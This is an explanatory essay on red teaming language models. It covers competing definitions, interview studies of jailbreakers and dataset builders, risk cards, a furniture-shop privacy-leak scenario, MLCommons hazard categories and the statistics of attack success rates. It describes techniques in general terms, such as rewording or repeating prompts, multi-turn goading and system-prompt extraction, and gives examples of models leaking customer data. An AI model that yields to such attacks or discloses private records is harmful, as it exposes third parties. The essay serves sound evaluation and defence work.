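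The word "non-malicious" in the definition covers both people hired to attack a model and people who attack it without permission. A company deciding how to respond to a report would want to know which kind of person sent it. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), including Derczynski, repeat the definition alongside the security field's distinction between white-hat hackers, whom a company typically hires, black-hat hackers, who are criminals, and grey-hat hackers, who break in uninvited but mean to improve security. They compare much academic work on attacking language models to grey-hat hacking, because the researchers usually have no mandate from the companies whose models they attack. In the 80 peer-reviewed papers they surveyed, standard precautions such as warning the vendor before publication were not widespread.

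The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to limit-seeking and dependence on a community. The researchers recruited people known for jailbreaking and mostly left their casual use of the models out of the analysis, so the activity was bound to look limit-seeking. And people found through online discussions and each other's recommendations will naturally turn out to depend on a community. Only the alchemist mindset owes little to the recruitment, so it is probably the most interesting finding of the five. It is also the least suitable for a definition, because a tester who understood exactly why an attack worked would still be red teaming.

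The paper also gives a broader definition, which avoids some of these difficulties. It defines red teaming as the semi-structured use of various techniques to deliberately produce adversarial content, and the sharing of the results with peers to benefit model development and public knowledge. This definition does not mention manual work, so someone who ran a scanner and shared the results could qualify. The term "semi-structured" overstates how organized some people were, since their notes were, in one participant's words, "a jumbled mess".

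Of the 28 participants, 24 were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to take part. They suggest that women's lower reported interest in tinkering with technology might explain why they found so few women, and leave the matter to future research. Lack of interest cannot easily explain the eight refusals, since those people were already doing the work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) has a similar imbalance. Its interviews covered 17 people involved in red teaming in China, mostly in organisations, and only two were women. Either group of participants may have missed failures that other people would have thought to look for.

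Inie and colleagues anticipate objections to their sample by explaining that they wanted to discover what people do, not estimate how many do it. They therefore mostly avoid giving numbers and use "most" for more than half, "many" or "several" for seven to 13, "some" for four to six and "few" for two or three. They value unusual cases as much as typical ones, because a method that only one person uses is still a method. This defence is convincing for the list of strategies but less so for the definition, which is a claim about what all red teaming has in common and can be refuted by one person who does it differently.

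### NVIDIA's definition

NVIDIA repeated the five features, including "manual" and "never malicious", in its February 2025 post on the study. It then gave a different definition, which its AI red team had developed by drawing on the interviews and a definition from SIGSEC. This one defines LLM red teaming as systematically testing models, and systems that contain them, to find vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose a risk to the systems running or using those models. It leaves out "manual" and "non-malicious", and "systematically" is close to the opposite of how most of the interviewees worked.

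The post then divides red teaming into two kinds. Security red teaming looks for ways to expose confidential data, tamper with the system or make it unavailable, which are the traditional concerns of computer security. Content-based red teaming looks for output that breaks a "behavior contract", a written or implicit specification of how the model should behave. Such output includes bigoted text, dangerous instructions and promises made on the model owner's behalf. NVIDIA explains the split partly by the fact that people with a security background have to assess a leak, while ethicists, lawyers or other specialists have to assess a bigoted answer.

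For a company, this is the more useful definition. NVIDIA uses red teaming to decide whether to release a model, and a manager can assign, schedule and review systematic testing more easily than work that resembles alchemy. However, the definition refers to risks to systems, while much of what content-based red teaming looks for is a risk to people. The behaviour contract also has to exist in some form before anyone can violate it, whereas the hobbyists of 2022 often discovered the limits by running into them. The other definition is best read as describing what a particular group of people were doing that winter, and this one as describing what a company should pay a team to do.

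The meaning of "red teaming" is still disputed. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites experts who consider attacking a model through prompts closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the traditional cybersecurity sense. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models, whereas red teaming originally also questioned the assumptions behind a whole project. NVIDIA's definition partly meets this objection by including the systems around a model, but a team following it could still test a product thoroughly without asking whether the company should build it.

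### From hobbyists to dataset builders

A later interview study used a different sample and gave a different picture of red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful output. They searched public repositories for such datasets, ranked the people behind them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76. All 22 who accepted had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

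Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search problem, in which the goal is to search all the text someone could type for inputs that make a model fail, efficiently and without repeatedly finding the same one. They judged their work by attack success rate, how much of the space of possible inputs they covered and how varied the results were. The other two saw red teaming as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single prompts, even though participants pointed out that a model that refuses a direct request may comply after several turns.

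Little of this resembles alchemy. One participant disliked rewriting prompts, which the earlier interviewees did for fun, saying it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". Some of the change is probably real, since researchers had built many tools in the intervening years. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found their participants through published datasets, and people who publish datasets are likely to think about scale and coverage, while those who post screenshots are more likely to see the activity as play. Professional teams inside companies are still little studied. Three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to talk.

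Some of the datasets draw on hobbyists' work. Four of the 22 participants built their datasets from people's interactions with models, and one of these four used an anonymous forum whose members discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Ten participants, including one of the four, reused existing collections, sometimes because little else was available and sometimes to compare their results fairly with earlier papers.

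One drawback of reusing a dataset is that the user also adopts its idea of what is harmful. One participant found that BeaverTails, a widely used collection, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that many entries were the same action in other words. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench collection after disagreeing with how its makers had labelled them. Participants who reused a dataset rarely challenged its categories in this way, and when evaluating a model they generally did not ask whom its failures would hurt.

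## Judging the harm and the evidence in a red-team finding

### What a risk card contains

A tester who wants to know whom a failure would hurt can start from a risk card, a format Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They distinguish a harm, such as a drowning, from a hazard, a possible source of harm such as a swimming pool. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. A model's behaviour is a hazard in this sense, and its risk depends on the setting. A tendency to make false claims is a high risk when someone asks about politics and perhaps a low one when someone is writing fiction.

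Existing tools did not link hazards well to the settings where models are used. General taxonomies of harm cover far more than any one product needs, and documentation for one model is hard to reuse for another. A risk card describes one risk, so testers can apply it to many models.

Each card has a title, a description and the risk's place in published taxonomies, such as those by Weidinger and colleagues and by Shelby and colleagues. It also pairs the people at risk with the kind of harm they face. Derczynski and colleagues list five groups: the model's providers, developers, people who read its text, people who publish the text, and outsiders whom the text describes. Outsiders can be especially vulnerable because they may never learn that the text exists. The harms include misrepresentation, unfair allocation of resources, privacy violations and legal trouble.

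The card also includes evidence or a realistic scenario, the conditions needed for harm, and a sample prompt with its output. The sample does not name the model, both because models change quickly and to make the card less useful to attackers. Below is an example card for the furniture shop's customer-service assistant. Its sample is invented, but a real card should have a genuine one.

| Field | Entry |
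|---|---|
| Title | Disclosure of another customer's order |
| Description | The assistant gives one customer the name, address or purchases of another |
| Categories | Leaking private information (Weidinger and colleagues); privacy violations (Shelby and colleagues) |
| People at risk and harms | Other customers: loss of privacy. The shop, as provider: legal harm |
| Scenario | A fraudster quotes a real order to a customer and demands a "delivery fee" |
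| Conditions for harm | The assistant can search all orders and the details are genuine. For fraud, the recipient must also misuse them |
| Sample prompt and output | A user claims to be collecting a neighbour's chair and asks where it is going. The assistant gives the neighbour's address |

The conditions matter most when a tester's finding only looks alarming. One of the paper's cards covers prompt extraction, in which a model reveals its system prompt. Harm follows only if an outsider obtains the real prompt, recognises it as real and acts on it, so a plausible prompt that the model invented does not meet the conditions.

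### Choosing cards and testing with them

Assessors first describe the application, then select the cards that fit it. Derczynski and colleagues suggest considering who will use the system, what they will type, how public the output will be and who is liable if something goes wrong. Their survey of risks includes aggression towards the user, which the furniture shop should test for. It also includes astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, which the shop can probably skip because it does not publish the assistant's replies.

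The next decision is who should do the testing. A suspected data leak should be tested by someone who knows data protection law, while people from a stereotyped group are the best judges of which stereotypes hurt them. The shop's own developers have a conflict of interest, which they can reduce but not remove by documenting their methods.

The assessors then attack the system by hand, one card at a time, using the sample prompt only as a starting point. They might reword it, turn it into a poem, change the model's settings or send the same prompt repeatedly. They record the prompts that failed as well as those that worked, and how many they tried. Most people in the interview study kept no such record. The assessors then write a report and add any new examples to the public collection of cards.

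Derczynski and colleagues prefer manual testing because automatic filters miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. Some filters treated every message containing "toot" as profane, which became a problem on the social network Mastodon, where users called their posts toots. Testers who see only a score also learn little about how the model fails. But manual testing is expensive and can distress testers. Derczynski and colleagues also warn that a company could fill in the cards without fixing any of the problems.

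### Who prompts and who is affected

Risk cards use the word "actors" for the people at risk. Inie and colleagues, including Derczynski, later objected that an actor is someone who does something. They use "actor" for the person who prompts the model and "subject" for the person the output affects. They avoid "victim" because a person who asks a model how to evade tax is affected by the answer but is not its victim.

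They also separate intended from unintended outcomes, depending on whether the user is trying to get harmful content. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of case, each illustrated here with an example from the interviews.

| | The output affects the person who prompts | The output affects someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A recipe for illegal drugs | A phone scam |
| Unintended | A counselling model suggests suicide to someone describing everyday problems | A model works worse for some groups of people than for others |

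The same output can belong in more than one cell. Interviewees said that a person might seek suggestions of self-harm or might receive them unprompted, so a tester may need to know what the person wanted as well as what the model wrote.

Leaks of personal information are harder to classify. Inie and colleagues group them with intended outcomes that affect the person prompting the model, apparently because that person receives the text. But the person harmed is usually the one whose information is leaked. The scheme is more useful if "subject" means the person who could be harmed, which moves most leaks to the right-hand column.

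Inie and colleagues contrast two conversations, and the distinction between actor and subject helps to explain the difference. In one, a person goads a model for twenty turns until it produces something toxic, and is unlikely to be shocked by the result. In the other, a model reveals sensitive information after twenty turns, which the researchers still consider a significant risk because nobody can predict when the model will do it again.

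A better explanation is that the harm falls on different people, since unpredictability cannot fully explain the difference when the next insult is equally hard to predict. The person who goads the model into an insult also reads it, and the effort shows that they wanted it. The effort required also means that an ordinary customer is unlikely to get the same reply by accident. In the leak, the attacker makes the effort and another customer is harmed. Twenty turns might take the attacker ten minutes, which is little work for a set of order records and does not protect the people named in them.

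Effort still matters somewhat for leaks, because fewer people will find one that takes skill. NVIDIA says in its post on red teaming that a failure after one sentence is often more concerning than one that takes complex manipulation over many turns. This rule is reasonable for insults in a private chat, but poor when the attacker gains and someone else loses. One interviewee thought a rude reply in a private chat hardly mattered, but saw real harm when people tricked social media bots into insulting others.

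### The MLCommons hazard categories

Derczynski co-authored *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) with many others. It sets out 13 categories of hazard. According to the paper, "a small number" of its authors did most of the work on the categories, but they are not named, so Derczynski may or may not have helped to write them. The next version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has 12 categories, and Derczynski is not listed as an author of that paper.

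AILuminate tests every model on the same 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each category of harm. The categories include violent crimes, hate, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. A group of other models judges the answers, and the final grade runs from Poor to Excellent. To be graded Excellent, a model can break the rules in no more than 0.1 per cent of its answers. The other grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system.

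A fixed list lets a buyer compare models on the same test, which is difficult if each assessor chooses different risk cards. However, the test does not fit any particular product closely. Vidgen and colleagues designed theirs around an adult chatting with a general-purpose assistant, and they warn that a good result does not automatically extend to customer service. AILuminate uses single prompts, so it cannot detect a leak that takes twenty turns. It also does not test a model connected to the furniture shop's order records.

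Some of the scoring rules favour consistency over accuracy, so medical or legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not it is true. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their categories classify hazardous content and were not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. Users can switch off two categories, sexual content and specialised advice, where they are irrelevant, which is a small step towards choosing cards for a deployment. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a paper on testing Arabic models, several leading AI companies have used the MLCommons categories as a reference point, but many organisations still use their own.

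### What one failure proves

NVIDIA argues that if a red teamer gets a model to fail once, that shows the model can fail that way. This is sound as long as the failure is real. A model asked for order records may make some up, and an automatic judge may misread a harmless answer. Vidgen and colleagues had people check 660 answers that their automatic judge had marked unsafe, and only 358 were. Someone should check a surprising failure before a company acts on it.

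NVIDIA also holds that a low benchmark score shows weakness. This is true only if the benchmark's prompts ask for something the model should refuse. Otherwise, a model could score badly by being helpful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. They also checked the set's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's rules. Answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline.

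NVIDIA adds that a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, because possible attacks are unlimited and developers can patch a model against known prompts. Hidden prompts, like those in AILuminate, make such patching harder but cannot cover every attack. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software to adapt prompts to a model, raising their effectiveness from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. The MLCommons researchers also worried about giving people a false sense of safety, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of a list of problems in version 0.5 of their benchmark that could have done so.

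But NVIDIA goes too far when it says that a set of existing prompts "can never indicate security". A good result cannot prove that failure is impossible, but it can show that failure is rare on a particular kind of prompt, which may be what a manager needs to know before releasing a product. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and testers have seen it disclose another customer's order once. That single failure is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand conversations, which would mean about ten disclosures a month, or one in a million, which would mean about one every eight years.

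### When attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates often measure different things, although such a rate seems to supply the missing frequency. *Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop version of the work by Chouldechova and colleagues, said that these rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The January 2026 version instead says that a comparison is sound when both rates accurately estimate quantities that are worth comparing.

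Their clearest example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own attack and 31 per cent for an established one called GCG. Huang's team generated 392 answers to each harmful request with their own attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the final judgement, but generated only one answer per request with GCG. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. Much of the apparent advantage could therefore come from repetition.

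Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had achieved 88 per cent on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a new attack should count as an advance only if it beats simple repetition. The 83 per cent result also shows why a low success rate per attempt gives little protection from an attacker who can keep trying.

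Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when the attacks are the same. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. On one system the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of the failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. On the other, the figures are 76 and 16 per cent, and the measured rate is 46 per cent. The judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet one system looks considerably safer.

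The furniture shop can still compare two models on its 500 test invoices if it makes the same number of attempts on each model and checks the judge's errors separately for each. It should not compare its result with another company's rate on different invoices. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that looks only for examples of failure, so their objection does not affect the claim that one failure proves failure is possible.

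### Figures for a release decision

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean results give a limit of 0.57 per cent. For the shop's 500 invoices, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. If the shop received 10,000 similar invoices a month, a perfect test result would still be compatible with about 60 leaks a month.

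Tests that resemble one another provide less information. If the 500 invoices were 50 originals in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same original, the standard correction would reduce them to the equivalent of about 263 independent tests. The problem is common. For example, the 43,090 prompts in the first MLCommons benchmark came from 725 sentence fragments. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested.

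Companies also need to report what they counted. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number matters because users receive individual responses.

A single failure can count in a system's favour when the question is how often it fails. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the failure rate is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. In 520 tests it would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. By Kaur's figures, seeing just one failure favours the lower rate by about seven to one, and seeing none favours it by about 14 to one. One failure still proves that the system can fail. For rare harms, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. Ruling out a rate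 of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes almost 30,000 tests without a failure.

Skilled red teamers may learn more from fewer attempts, but they have to count them correctly. If a tester sends twenty messages, adapting each to the last reply, they count as one attempt. How much the shop can learn from a failed attempt depends on how well the testers distinguish weak systems from sound ones. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of sound ones, so its failure to break a system favours soundness by nine to one. If the team still broke 90 per cent of weak systems but also broke 85 per cent of sound ones, the same failure would favour soundness by only 1.5 to one.

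The shop could estimate the first of these rates by removing the assistant's defences and asking several testers to attack it without telling them which version they have. The rate for sound systems is harder to estimate, because the shop would need an assistant it already knew to be sound.
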